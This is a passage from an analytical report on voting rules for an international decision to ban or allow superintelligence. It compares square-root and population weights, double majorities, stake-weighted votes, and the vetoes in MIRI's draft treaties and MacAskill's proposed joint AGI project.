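| India | 0.5% | 4.6% | 17.9% |
| United States | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.3% |
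| Iceland | 0.5% | 0.08% | 0.005% |

With square-root weights, the largest 36 or so states could together win a majority, compared with the largest seven under population weights. A winning majority could represent as little as about 19% of humanity, compared with 3.4% if each state had an equal vote (own calculations).

These are weights, but Penrose's result is about power. *Penrose voting system and optimal quota* finds that a suitable threshold makes each member's power nearly proportional to its weight. If all members vote at random, the weighted total of yes votes roughly follows a bell curve, and the suitable threshold is about one standard deviation above the middle, where the curve is almost a straight line. For 193 states with square-root weights, that would be about 55% of the total weight (own calculation, using the normal approximation). This threshold doesn't account for how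 bad a mistaken approval would be, and an assembly that wanted two-thirds or more for safety reasons would have to adjust the weights to restore equal influence.

Kurz and colleagues mention that Poland's president and prime minister took up the rule in the negotiations on the EU's Lisbon Treaty, and remark that politicians tend to invoke Penrose when it suits their interests. Poland, like most medium-sized and small countries, would have done better under the rule than under population weights. The EU did not adopt it.

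### When weights should follow population

The weak point of the square-root rule is its assumption that people vote as if tossing coins. *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* explicitly assumes that voters in each country decide independently of one another. Under this assumption, results in large countries would nearly always be extremely close. With 1.44 billion random votes, the yes share would almost never differ from 50% by more than 0.01 percentage points.

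People in one country hear the same politicians and follow much of the same news, so their opinions of superintelligence will probably move together. Suppose instead that every national yes share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The chance that one citizen decides the result in a country of N citizens is then 1/N. Giving citizens of every country equal influence requires each country's power to be proportional to N, so India should have 3,711 times Iceland's power rather than 61 times (own derivation).

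Kurz and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a different kind of decision. In their model, countries choose a point on a scale, such as the strictness of a regulation, and each representative wants what the median citizen of their country wants. Big countries get an advantage if citizens' views are independent, because the median of a large group is likely to be close to the centre of world opinion, where the deciding vote usually lies. Square-root weights are then enough to give everyone equal influence. But if people in the same country tend to share opinions, even a big country's median can be far from the centre, and the advantage disappears.

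It takes very little shared opinion to do this. They write each person's view as the sum of a national component, with variance σ_H², and a personal one, with variance σ_G². If both follow a normal distribution, the median view in a country of n people has a variance of about

πσ_G²/(2n) + σ_H².

The first term is tiny for any real country, so the second soon dominates. If the national component has only one-hundredth of the standard deviation of the personal one, India's fair weight rises from 61 times Iceland's to about 3,640 times (own calculation from their formulas). This figure is only a rough guide, because the result holds for many countries, none of them dominant, and India and China are far from negligible. Kurz and colleagues recommend weights that make the Shapley value proportional to population, but accept that someone drafting a constitution might have moral reasons to ignore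 present differences between nations.

Barberà and Jackson use social groups to explain the choice between the two rules. In their model, each country consists of blocks, such as farmers or union members. Members of a block all think alike, and different blocks decide independently. If blocks are the same size everywhere, a large country has more of them, their opinions partly cancel out, and its weight should grow with about the square root of its population. If every country has the same number of blocks, a large country's blocks are bigger, their opinions cancel out no more than a small country's do, and weight should be proportional to population.

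Barberà and Jackson tested both versions against two sets of EU voting weights. Square-root weights, calculated with blocks of one million people, explained 96% of the variation in the weights of the Nice Treaty of 2000, while population explained 81%. The draft EU Constitution of 2003 weighted votes directly by population. The comparison shows which assumption would justify each rule, but not which is true. Barberà and Jackson expect the truth to lie between the two assumptions, since Luxembourg surely has more than one block but fewer than Germany.

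Their aim also differs from Penrose's, because they want the greatest total satisfaction, even if citizens of some countries get less of it. Suppose three countries have one, one and three citizens, and each citizen votes by tossing a coin. With population weights, the largest country decides every vote, and the outcome goes against the majority of the five citizens in 6 of the 32 possible cases. With one vote per country, this happens in only 2 cases. But if the third country has seven citizens, the rule that gives the greatest total satisfaction lets it decide alone.

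The case for population weights over square-root weights in a vote on superintelligence is fairly strong if the aim is equal influence, because square-root weights are justified by an independence between voters that is very unlikely here. The case is weaker if the aim is to reflect what people want, because it then relies on Barberà and Jackson's assumptions. They assume that each country's opinion forms independently of the others', which wouldn't hold if an AI accident caused a global scare or an alliance voted together. In their block model, they also assume that representatives follow the majority in their country, which many governments don't.

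One of their results is that the best threshold follows from the same ratio of harms as Weitzman's, whichever weights negotiators choose. Nice's threshold of 73.9% would be right if an unwanted change hurt people about 3 times as much as an unwanted status quo, and the draft Constitution's 65% would be right if it hurt them about 1.86 times as much. Negotiators could therefore choose the threshold and the weights separately, although the threshold still affects each country's power.

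### Combined counts

Governments that can't agree on one way to count votes can require a proposal to pass under several, as the Council of the European Union does with its double majority of 55% of states and 65% of population. Counting states protects small countries from large ones, while the population requirement protects large countries from being outvoted by many small ones.

Under a further clause, a minority can block a decision on population grounds only if it includes at least four states. Without this clause, Germany, France and Italy could block any decision by themselves, because they have 47% of the EU's people (own calculation).

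The same rule for the whole world would require 107 states with 65% of humanity. The 87 smallest states, which have 2.4% of the world's people, could together block a proposal. India and China have enough people to block one too. The four-state clause would hardly restrain them, because the two other states they needed could be as small as Tuvalu and Nauru (own calculations).

Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, the parties first try to reach consensus on tightening controls on a chemical the treaty already covers. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided this includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it. An earlier version of this rule required the approving countries to account for at least half of all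 consumption of the chemicals, which favoured the biggest users.

Blocking a two-thirds majority takes about 67 of the nearly 200 parties, but roughly 25 industrialised countries can defeat a proposal within their own group. Requiring a majority in each group made the rule safer for both rich and poor countries to accept. The precedent is encouraging for a binding vote on superintelligence, although in practice the parties have adopted these changes by consensus. The rule also covers only adjustments to existing controls, since new chemicals require an amendment that each country ratifies for itself. Negotiators of a superintelligence treaty with two groups would first have to decide which countries belonged to each, and whether AI-developing countries should form one of them.

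Richard Hudson of the Center for War/Peace Studies proposed a voting system for the UN General Assembly that he called the Binding Triad. Each state would still vote once, but the Assembly would count the states in favour, the people they represent and their contributions to the UN budget. A resolution that won all three counts would be binding. The Foreign Service Journal (2006) presents the system as a remedy for an Assembly with "one nation, one vote and no power".

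With a two-thirds threshold in each count, any of three groups could block a resolution: 65 small states, India and China together, or the United States and China, which together pay about two-fifths of the regular budget. Hudson wanted to give the Assembly power that large states could safely accept. These vetoes would make that power safe for them, but would also make it very hard for the Assembly to change anything.

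Requiring a proposal to pass a second count never makes it more likely to succeed, and sometimes stops a proposal that passed the first. If a proposal had a 60% chance in each of three counts and the counts were independent, it would pass all three only 22% of the time (own calculation). The counts use the same votes, so the true figure would be higher, but it couldn't exceed 60%.

Every added count therefore favours the default. If the Assembly used the Binding Triad, the United States and China could together block a ban today, or block the repeal of a ban already in force, even if all other states wanted the change. A cautious treaty might use a single count to impose the ban and two or three to lift it, though a government that wanted superintelligence would see that this makes the ban much harder to lift than to impose.

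Adding a voting requirement changes little unless it lets someone block proposals they couldn't already block. The Nice Treaty required a proposal to win 255 of 345 weighted votes, a majority of member states, and 62% of the population. Barberà and Jackson cite calculations by Bräuninger and König that a proposal with enough weighted votes would seldom have failed either of the other two requirements. The population requirement gave Germany very slightly more power, but otherwise the two extra requirements made almost no difference.

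A single weight can combine states and population, which avoids the additional veto that a double majority creates. Schwartzberg favours replacing one vote per country with weighted votes that reflect the realities of power. If each country's weight were the average of its share of states and its share of population, India would have about 9% of the votes and Iceland 0.26%. Blocking a two-thirds decision would then take about a dozen of the largest states or the 117 smallest. Under a double majority, India and China could block it by themselves, as could the 65 smallest states (own calculations). Because blocking is harder with averaged weights, it is easier both to impose a ban and to lift one. Small and large countries also have less protection against each other, and both may prefer the double majority when a proposal would be irreversible.

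## Weighting votes by affected interest

Population weights count a dying patient and a healthy student equally, although superintelligence might save the patient's life and make the student's degree worthless. Voting weight could instead follow affected interest, so that people with more to gain or lose would have more votes. This idea comes from the all-affected principle, which holds that anyone whom a collective decision affects should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, *The All-Affected Principle*, 2024).

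### Who has a say

Political theorists have mostly used the principle of affected interests to settle who may vote, not how much each vote should count. In 2007 Robert Goodin argued that, taken strictly, the principle would ideally give almost everyone on earth a vote on almost every decision, wherever it was made. Suppose a town can build either a bridge that would change life only for northerners or a clinic that would change life only for southerners. If only people whom the decision actually affects may vote, nobody knows who they are until the vote is over, so the town has to include everyone whom any possible decision could affect. The town could also have spent the money somewhere else, so people there would need a vote too.

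Goodin admitted that his reading of the all-affected principle was impractical. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, thinks it is the only coherent reading, but objects that a principle with no boundaries in the ideal case can't help anyone draw the boundaries needed in practice. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, would count only the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and the capacity to take.

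For a verdict on superintelligence, even this narrower version includes everyone alive, because many AI scientists foresee a risk of human extinction. The rival all-subjected principle, which *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024) examines, also includes everyone, because it gives a say to all who are subject to a law and a worldwide ban would bind everybody. Goodin's conclusion is therefore unremarkable here, although it looks absurd for a town budget.

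### Votes in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it, meaning the difference the decision makes to how well their life goes. Money counts only as far as it improves a life, and feeling strongly does not by itself create a stake. They argue that equal votes are disrespectful when stakes are very unequal, because people with little to lose can then overrule people whose lives depend on the result.

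They also prove a theorem about outcomes. Let I(yes) and I(no) measure how well a person would do under approval and under refusal. The person's voting weight is

|f(I(yes)) − f(I(no))|,

where f is a function that can make a given gain count for more when the person is badly off. If everyone votes for their own interest, the yes votes add up all the gains from approval and the no votes add up all the losses. Yes therefore wins exactly when the gains are larger.

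When votes are weighted by stake, a simple majority of the weight is enough. Equal votes with Weitzman's threshold produce the same result if stakes are equal among supporters and equal among opponents. Negotiators who weighted votes by stake and also raised the threshold because approval would hurt its opponents more would be counting the same harm twice.

*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) defends weighting votes by stake with a case of three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail by two to one if votes are equal, but pass if votes are weighted by stake, so everyone gets the result that matters most to them.

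In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin defends equal votes for ordinary legislatures because people's stakes roughly balance out over a wide range of issues. He concedes that this might not work for a body with one task, such as a water board. An assembly that decided only whether to allow superintelligence would be such a body, and the losing side could not expect to make up for its loss on other issues.

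A common worry is that weighting votes by stakes would favour the rich, who have more property to lose. Angell and Huseby reply that a poor community's interest in keeping its way of life can be stronger than a billionaire's interest in one more investment. But they reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's version, in which a theory of social justice determines the stakes. People disagree about how much extra a gain for the worst-off should count, and choosing this extra weight settles part of that dispute before anyone votes. Leaving it out doesn't avoid the problem, since counting all gains equally is also a contested view of justice.

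Stake weights also differ from the weights in Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's model, which gives more accurate voters more votes. Under stake weights, an AI researcher and a bus driver with equal stakes would have equal votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept extra votes for the well informed only if all voters want the same thing. Otherwise, they want experts to influence the result by persuading others.

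### When extinction is the main risk

If the main question is whether superintelligence would kill everyone, each voter has one life at stake, so the rule comes close to one person, one vote. Wealth and nationality make little difference to a voter's weight.

This holds only if every life counts the same. If the weights measured years of life instead, a 20-year-old who could expect 60 more years would have six times the weight of a 75-year-old who could expect 10. Small children would have the most to lose but couldn't vote. On major political questions, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have the whole electorate represent children, so parents would get no extra votes. Nobody can involve people not yet born in a present decision, as Tännsjö notes in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*.

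### When people stand to gain different amounts

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it, counting only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 years if it succeeds and everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true if x is below about 97%. If success gave people only 60 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom says his analysis does not on its own imply any policy.

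The limit differs for each person. The table applies his formula to people with 5, 40 and 50 years left to live, and shows how many years each would gain on average from a launch with a 5% risk (own calculations).

| Years left without superintelligence | Highest risk worth taking, if success gives 60 years | Average gain at 5% risk | Highest risk worth taking, if success gives 1,400 years | Average gain at 5% risk |
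|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | 52 years | 99.6% | 1,325 years |
| 40 | 33% | 17 years | 97% | 1,290 years |
| 50 | 17% | 7 years | 96% | 1,280 years |

Suppose a person's stake is the number of years they would gain if superintelligence succeeds. If success gives everyone 60 more years of life, a seriously ill person with 5 years left gains 55 years, 5.5 times as much as a healthy person with 50 years left, who gains 10. If it gives everyone 1,400 years, their stakes differ by less than 4%. Stake weights therefore differ most when people expect useful but limited medical progress, and are nearly equal when people expect to live for centuries.

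Voting weights would also differ with wealth, occupation and country. Bostrom argues that poor people have less to lose and, on average, fewer years left, even though poor countries have younger populations. A 30-year-old translator who expects machines to take over her work has more at stake than one about to retire. Citizens of the country that builds superintelligence may gain more than others. National power is harder to count, because under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's definition it matters only when it affects people's lives. A government could still claim that its citizens would be in danger if a rival built superintelligence first.

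A person's age and health don't determine how they will vote. Haggstrom writes in *Full speed ahead* that he is 58. Bostrom's formula would give him a large interest in an early launch even at considerable risk, but he calls the case for speed abhorrent and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Others may vote for a later launch even if an early one would raise their own life expectancy, for their children's sake or because they want to live in a world they understand.

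### An example with three groups

Suppose 100 people vote on lifting a ban. A catastrophe would kill them all at once, and everyone votes for whichever option gives them more good years on average. For the workers, the last column includes the effects of both better medicine and losing their jobs. All the numbers are invented.

| Group | Voters | Good years each under the ban | Good years each if superintelligence succeeds |
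|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill | 20 | 5 | 40 |
| Healthy, with secure incomes | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| Workers who would lose their jobs | 30 | 30 | 25 |

If p is the probability of catastrophe, lifting the ban changes a person's expected good years by (1 − p) × (years if it succeeds) − (years under the ban). A person votes to lift the ban if the change is positive and to keep it if the change is negative, and the size of the change is the weight of their vote. The next table gives the results for three values of p when every year counts equally and a simple majority decides (own calculations).

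| Probability of catastrophe | Change for each ill person | Change for each healthy person | Change for each worker | Equal votes, yes to no | Weighted votes, yes to no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +33 | +2.5 | −6.25 | 70 to 30, ban lifted | 785 to 187.5, ban lifted |
| 15% | +29 | −2.5 | −8.75 | 20 to 80, ban stays | 580 to 387.5, ban lifted |
| 30% | +23 | −10 | −12.5 | 20 to 80, ban stays | 460 to 875, ban stays |

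When the risk passes 10%, the healthy group changes sides and equal voting keeps the ban, but stake-weighted voting still lifts it until the risk reaches about 20%. If lifting the ban required two-thirds of the votes or of the weight, the two methods would disagree only between 10% and about 12%.

When the risk of death is 15%, stake weights let twenty ill people overrule eighty others. A defender of these weights can say that the twenty gain 580 years in total, while the eighty lose fewer than 400. The eighty can reply that each of them would face a 15% chance of death for somebody else's cure, and that adding up years ignores whether they consented.

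The weights also give few or no votes to people whose possible gains and losses nearly balance. At a risk of exactly 10%, they cancel out for the healthy group, so half the electorate has no votes, although each of them has a one-in-ten chance of being killed. An assembly could avoid this by weighting each person's vote by the gap between the best and worst that might happen to them, which is 40 years for the ill, 50 for the healthy and 30 for the workers. At a risk of 15%, the ban would then stay by 3,400 votes to 800, and the results in all three rows of the table would match those of equal votes (own calculations). This measure protects people who could lose their lives, but it no longer guarantees the result with the greatest total benefit.

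### Who would measure the stakes

Somebody would have to set p, the official risk, before counting the votes, but much of the voters' disagreement is about p. In the example, the ill have 68% of the total weight if p is 5%, but 34% if it is 30% (own calculation). Whoever made the forecast could largely decide the verdict. If voters used their own forecasts instead, anyone certain of either a cure or a catastrophe could claim a large stake, and people who were unsure would have the least weight.

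Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote is still necessary once the stakes are known, because the size of a person's stake doesn't show which option they prefer. Their argument is convincing for a new airport, where officials know who lives nearby but not who wants the jobs. It is less convincing for the first measure in the example, since the calculation that gives a voter's weight also shows whether that voter gains or loses. An official who could work out everyone's stakes would already know how each person would vote, except for those who cared about something other than their own good years.

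Asking people how much they have at stake also invites them to overstate it to get more votes, as Goodin warns. In the example, at a risk of 15%, the ban would stay if each healthy voter claimed to lose 6.4 years instead of 2.5 (own calculation). One remedy is to give everyone the same number of points a year to spread over many decisions, so that claiming a large stake in one means giving up influence on others. This doesn't work for an assembly that makes only one decision.

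Developers would gain the most money. Suppose superintelligence raised an AI company owner's income from $10 million to $1 billion a year, and a poor family's from $1,000 to $10,000. In dollars, the owner gains 110,000 times as much. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, a common assumption in economics, the owner's stake is only twice the family's, because the owner's income grew a hundredfold and the family's tenfold (own calculations). So a reasonable measure of stakes removes most of the developers' advantage, but they would still have more votes than the poor family.

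Parties could also create stakes on purpose to gain votes. *Thesis Proposal Review* gives the example of Sherlock, who bets £500 that Mary will accept a proposal of marriage. Her answer affects him, but he gets no say in it. By the same reasoning, a company shouldn't earn votes by borrowing money for data centres if it could repay the loan only with profits from superintelligence. A treaty could ignore investments made after a certain date, though companies and governments have already invested a great deal. Developers may also claim extra votes because a ban needs their cooperation, but that claim is based on their power, not on what they stand to lose.

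If governments cast the votes, stake weights could work against the people whose stakes they reflect, as population weights can. A government could use the extra votes it got for its seriously ill citizens to keep the ban those citizens wanted to end.

### Reserved seats and delaying powers

An assembly can protect people with high stakes without measuring those stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey cite second chambers, judicial review and extra attention to minorities in committees as existing practices that their principle supports. Negotiators could reserve seats for the groups most exposed to the decision, as New Zealand did when it created parliamentary seats for Māori in 1867. Patients' organisations, trade unions and the countries most dependent on threatened jobs might each elect some members.

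The number of seats is still a kind of weight, but negotiators would fix it once, by bargaining, instead of changing it with every new forecast. A modest number would rarely change the result. In the example, at a risk of 15%, twenty extra seats for the ill would raise the yes vote from 20 out of 100 to 40 out of 120. The seats would mainly let their holders question experts, propose amendments and trade votes when the assembly was closely divided. People would also dispute who speaks for patients, since a charity that takes money from AI companies might apply for one of the seats.

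Another option is a delaying power like that of Britain's House of Lords, which can hold up most bills for about a year but can't stop them. If the assembly voted to lift a ban, representatives of threatened workers could require a second vote twelve months later. That would give everyone time to examine the safety case. The representatives would also have no reason to exaggerate the workers' stake, since the delay would be the same length whatever they claimed.

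Delaying superintelligence would harm people who can't wait for it. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, which comes to about 62 million over a year's delay (own calculation). Superintelligence would prevent only some of these deaths, and not immediately. The seriously ill would need the opposite of a delaying power, such as a right to call a new vote before the normal interval between votes has passed. But if several groups had that right, votes on the ban would be more frequent, which would raise the chance that one of the votes lifted it by mistake.

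## Special standing for countries that develop AI

A country that can build superintelligence can defeat a ban by refusing to join it. It may therefore ask for a permanent seat, extra votes or a veto in return for joining, regardless of how much its people have at stake.

### Which countries could claim it

If special standing depends on having the leading AI laboratories, the United States and China have the strongest claims. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. These estimates are rough and come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a ban. But they suggest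 that countries' claims could be ranked by how long a ban would hold if each stayed out.

Counting computing capacity would extend special standing to a few more countries. A state with large data centres but no leading laboratory, such as the United Arab Emirates, could rent them to a foreign company that wanted to escape a ban. Such a state has a weaker claim to special standing, because it depends on other countries continuing to sell it chips.

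Special standing based on chip supply would favour Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines needed to produce them. The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), and also counts Japan, South Korea and Germany as essential suppliers. These countries could stop others from building superintelligence by refusing to supply them.

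Taiwan has the best claim to special standing on this ground but probably wouldn't get it. Most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state, and China would object to giving it a seat. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of his list of founding members to make China more likely to join.

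Any of these advantages could disappear within a few years, so a permanent privilege for today's leaders could soon belong to countries that no longer lead. Negotiators could avoid this by reviewing the list of privileged countries every few years, but the countries on it would then have a reason to keep up their AI programmes.

### Extra votes and two kinds of veto

Extra votes have little effect until they amount to a veto. Suppose 193 states decide by a two-thirds majority and each has one vote. The United States then needs 64 allies to block a proposal. With ten votes, it needs 58. With 97 votes, it can block alone, because the other 192 states have only 66.4% of the total. The United States and China could block together if they had 48 votes each. Under a three-quarters threshold, 65 votes would be enough for one country to block alone (own calculations, assuming every state votes).

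A formal veto can block a decision to allow superintelligence, a decision to restrict it, or both. The first kind of veto protects against mistaken approval, and the second against mistaken refusal. A country that expects to build superintelligence first would prefer a veto over restrictions, while one that fears losing the race would prefer a veto over approval.

A country that can veto new restrictions can also undermine a ban it has already accepted. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a training run of fixed size could achieve what took 243 times as much computation at the start (own calculation). Their draft would slow this progress by banning much of the research behind it, but they expect some to continue. A country that could block every attempt to tighten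 the limits might only have to wait until a legal training run became dangerous.

### Consent and self-interest

The case for giving these countries special standing is that they can defeat a ban. Scher and colleagues conclude that no agreement is viable without both the United States and China, and Maggi and Morelli expected that the best rule would give more powerful members a veto.

But a country's ability to break a ban supports giving it a veto only over decisions to restrict development. If the other parties lifted a ban over American objections, American laboratories would not help stop a Chinese project. Chip suppliers could stop one, at least for a while, so they have a better practical case for a veto over decisions to allow development.

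Even a veto over restricting superintelligence may be needed only when states decide whether to join the agreement, and every state already has that veto because it can refuse to sign. A defender of special standing could answer that governments can also leave, so their consent has to last. The strength of this answer depends on how much they would lose by leaving.

The main objection to special standing is that developers' governments would judge cases in which they have a stake. If a test showed that an American company's system was dangerous, the American government would vote knowing that a restriction could affect its tax revenue, jobs and military plans. Suppose the other states would pass 90% of the needed restrictions, and two AI-developing countries each block half of those whatever the evidence. If the two act independently, fewer than a quarter of the needed restrictions pass (own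 calculation with invented numbers).

These governments also know more about the technology than most others, which is a good reason to listen to them. But a government that can veto restrictions has less reason to share what it knows, since it can block them without persuading anybody.

Rivalry between the United States and China reduces the problem, because each would examine the other's safety claims closely. But this protects other countries only while the two disagree. If both expected to gain from superintelligence, neither would use its veto on anyone else's behalf.

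### MIRI's two drafts

MIRI produced two drafts in 2025 that give AI-developing countries very different standing. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other is Scher and colleagues' November agreement, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses. Both prohibit superintelligence and any training run of more than 10^24 computing operations, which is slightly fewer than models near the frontier took in 2025. Both drafts describe their numbers as guesses.

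The table compares who has to agree to each move, based on this report's own reading of the two texts. The figures for the book-site treaty assume that all fifteen council members vote, unless another number is given.

| Article | Move | Book-site treaty | November agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Raise or lower the compute limit permanently | 8 of 15 council members, or 6 if only 10 attend | The United States and China |
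| III | Change the limit for 30 days in an emergency | The Director-General | The Director-General |
| IV | Exempt a type of project from the limit | 10 of 15, if the Director-General considers it safe | The technical body, unless either country vetoes it |
| IV | Approve a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | The agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors |
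| X | Order an inspection of a suspected site | 8 of 15 | The United States and China |
| XII | Sabotage or attack a project as a last resort | Any party | Any party |
| XIV | Amend the agreement, including the ban | Every party | The United States and China |

The book-site treaty reserves five of the council's fifteen seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. The other ten rotate among elected members, who serve two-year terms. Every council member has one vote, so the five countries' only privilege is that their seats are permanent. If all 193 UN members joined and the other 188 shared the ten elected seats equally, each would sit on the council about 5% of the time. A permanent member would therefore cast about 19 times as many votes in the long run (own calculations). The permanent seats match countries' roles in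 AI poorly, because Russia would have one and the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would not.

Six council votes could be enough to raise the worldwide compute limit. The Director-General, who heads the treaty's agency, proposes a change, and the council tries to reach consensus. If it hasn't done so within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. The quorum is ten members, so a vote of six to four would pass, and fewer than six votes could be enough if abstentions didn't count as votes. All six votes could come from elected members while the United States and China were absent. If everyone attended, eight elected members could outvote all five permanent ones.

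This wouldn't lift the ban, because Article I still prohibits superintelligence, and every party must accept any change to that article. Article XIV also requires an amendment for "fundamental revisions" to the purposes of the technical articles, and a government could argue that raising the limit to, say, 10^28 operations was such a revision. But Article XI sends disputes to the council, so the members who had raised the limit could also decide whether they had the authority to raise it.

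The Director-General is a stronger safeguard, since the council can't raise the limit until the Director-General proposes it. Replacing a reluctant Director-General takes two-thirds of those voting, or ten votes if all fifteen members vote. Exempting a type of project, such as medical technology, also takes two-thirds. It would therefore be harder to make an exception for medicine than to raise the limit for everybody, which is probably an oversight. Requiring two-thirds of all fifteen members both to grant an exemption and to raise the limit would fix this, and low attendance would no longer reduce the number of votes needed.

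The same numbers apply to lowering the limit. If all fifteen members vote, it takes eight to stop a change, but six can stop one by staying away, because the remaining nine are not a quorum. The Director-General can tighten the limits alone for thirty days, but they go back to the old level unless the council approves the change. The five permanent members and one ally could therefore end an emergency restriction by staying away from the vote.

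In the November agreement, the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. Either can block a change to the limit, a budget or a new Director-General, and can veto the technical body's decisions. Inspectors from both countries must also give written approval for every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, wherever it takes place. A British university would need approval from both for a run of that size, but Britain would have no such power over American or Chinese runs.

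The vetoes held by the United States and China protect each country from the other, but they don't protect other countries from a decision the two make together. If both agreed to allow superintelligence, they could amend the agreement that day. Other parties can recommend amendments, but the council doesn't have to adopt them. In the book-site treaty, any party, including one with no AI industry, could block the same amendment.

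Scher and colleagues argue that the small council reflects where power lies, and that an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties have to approve a change. They leave open which other countries might join. Each new member would get the same veto. If every member independently had an 80% chance of supporting a change, it would pass 64% of the time with two members and 33% with five (own calculation). A larger council would therefore be less likely to approve something hastily, but also less likely to tighten limits as the technology improves.

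The problem of a country judging its own case is clearest in Article X. An inspection needs consensus, so the United States can block an inspection of an American site and China can block one of a Chinese site. Either can also block a finding under Article XI that it has broken the agreement. Each country would still have its own intelligence services, full access to the technical body's information and the right to take "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to airstrikes. A veto over inspections therefore removes one of the mildest remedies while leaving the most dangerous one in place. It would be better to exclude the accused country from the vote. In a council of two, its rival would then decide alone, but the draft already limits inspections to twenty a year in each country, which would limit any abuse.

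Both drafts make it hard for a country to leave. It must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Other parties may attack it afterwards if they have credible evidence that it is working on superintelligence. If governments believed they could enforce these terms, a developer's continued consent would matter less, and the case for giving it a veto after it had joined would be weaker. But few other countries could enforce them against the United States or China.

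### A joint project with an American majority

MacAskill proposes an international project that would first build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, and eventually superintelligence. The proposal does not include a vote on whether to build them. Members would agree not to train models above 10^27 operations outside the project without its approval, a limit 1,000 times MIRI's. He describes the plan as unfinished and expects many of its details to be wrong.

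The United States would own 52% of the project. Eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, which mainly means not training frontier models without permission. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would match ownership, except that companies would have no votes.

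Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Everyone else together has at most 48% of the votes and can pass nothing without it. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States therefore needs at least five other founders to pass a major decision, and any four founders can block one (own calculations).

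The requirement for two-thirds of the votes may restrain the United States much less than it seems, because some of the shares might carry no votes. MacAskill doesn't say whether the 10% for countries in good standing would count if those countries hadn't joined, or how to treat shares that nobody has bought yet. The table shows three possibilities (own calculations).

| Shares that carry votes | Total | American share of the votes | Can the United States reach two-thirds alone? |
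|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | 100% | 52% | No, it needs 14.7 points more |
| All but the 23% for later members | 77% | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' shares | 67% | 77.6% | Yes |

The middle row would apply before any of the 23% had gone on sale, and again if companies bought all of it. In either case, only the requirement for six founders would stop the United States from making major decisions alone. The summary of the plan includes that requirement, but the draft treaty in the appendix leaves it out. Under that draft, the United States could then choose the AI's values, release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and amend the treaty without anyone else's support.

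The list of major decisions also leaves out training a model, although it includes deploying one. If an uncontrollable system could do harm before anybody deployed it, the decision to train it would be the most important one, and the United States could take it as an ordinary decision. The draft treaty limits this somewhat by requiring two-thirds of the votes to approve a policy on how development proceeds as the risks grow. As physical safeguards, leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres, and if the technology allows it, decrypting a model's weights would require two-thirds of the founders. If one founder could use a switch alone, New Zealand would have a veto that the voting rules don't give it.

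MacAskill concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get some international control. He modelled the project on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because newcomers could receive up to 17% of the votes, which would have cut 60.1% to 49.9%. The starting share was probably closer to 61% (own calculation).

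Intelsat's rule for important decisions was better designed than a fixed two-thirds majority. Under the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), fourteen kinds of decision needed yes votes that exceeded the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 percentage points. The United States could not make such a decision alone, however large its share became. With 77.6% of the votes, as in the last row of the table, it would need a total of 90.1%, and therefore more than half of the other members' votes (own calculation).

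American allies could delay these decisions more easily than they could block them. On some subjects, including budgets and launches, the required margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5 points after sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the United States could go ahead with their support even if all of Europe objected. Forethought reports that in practice members made most decisions unanimously.

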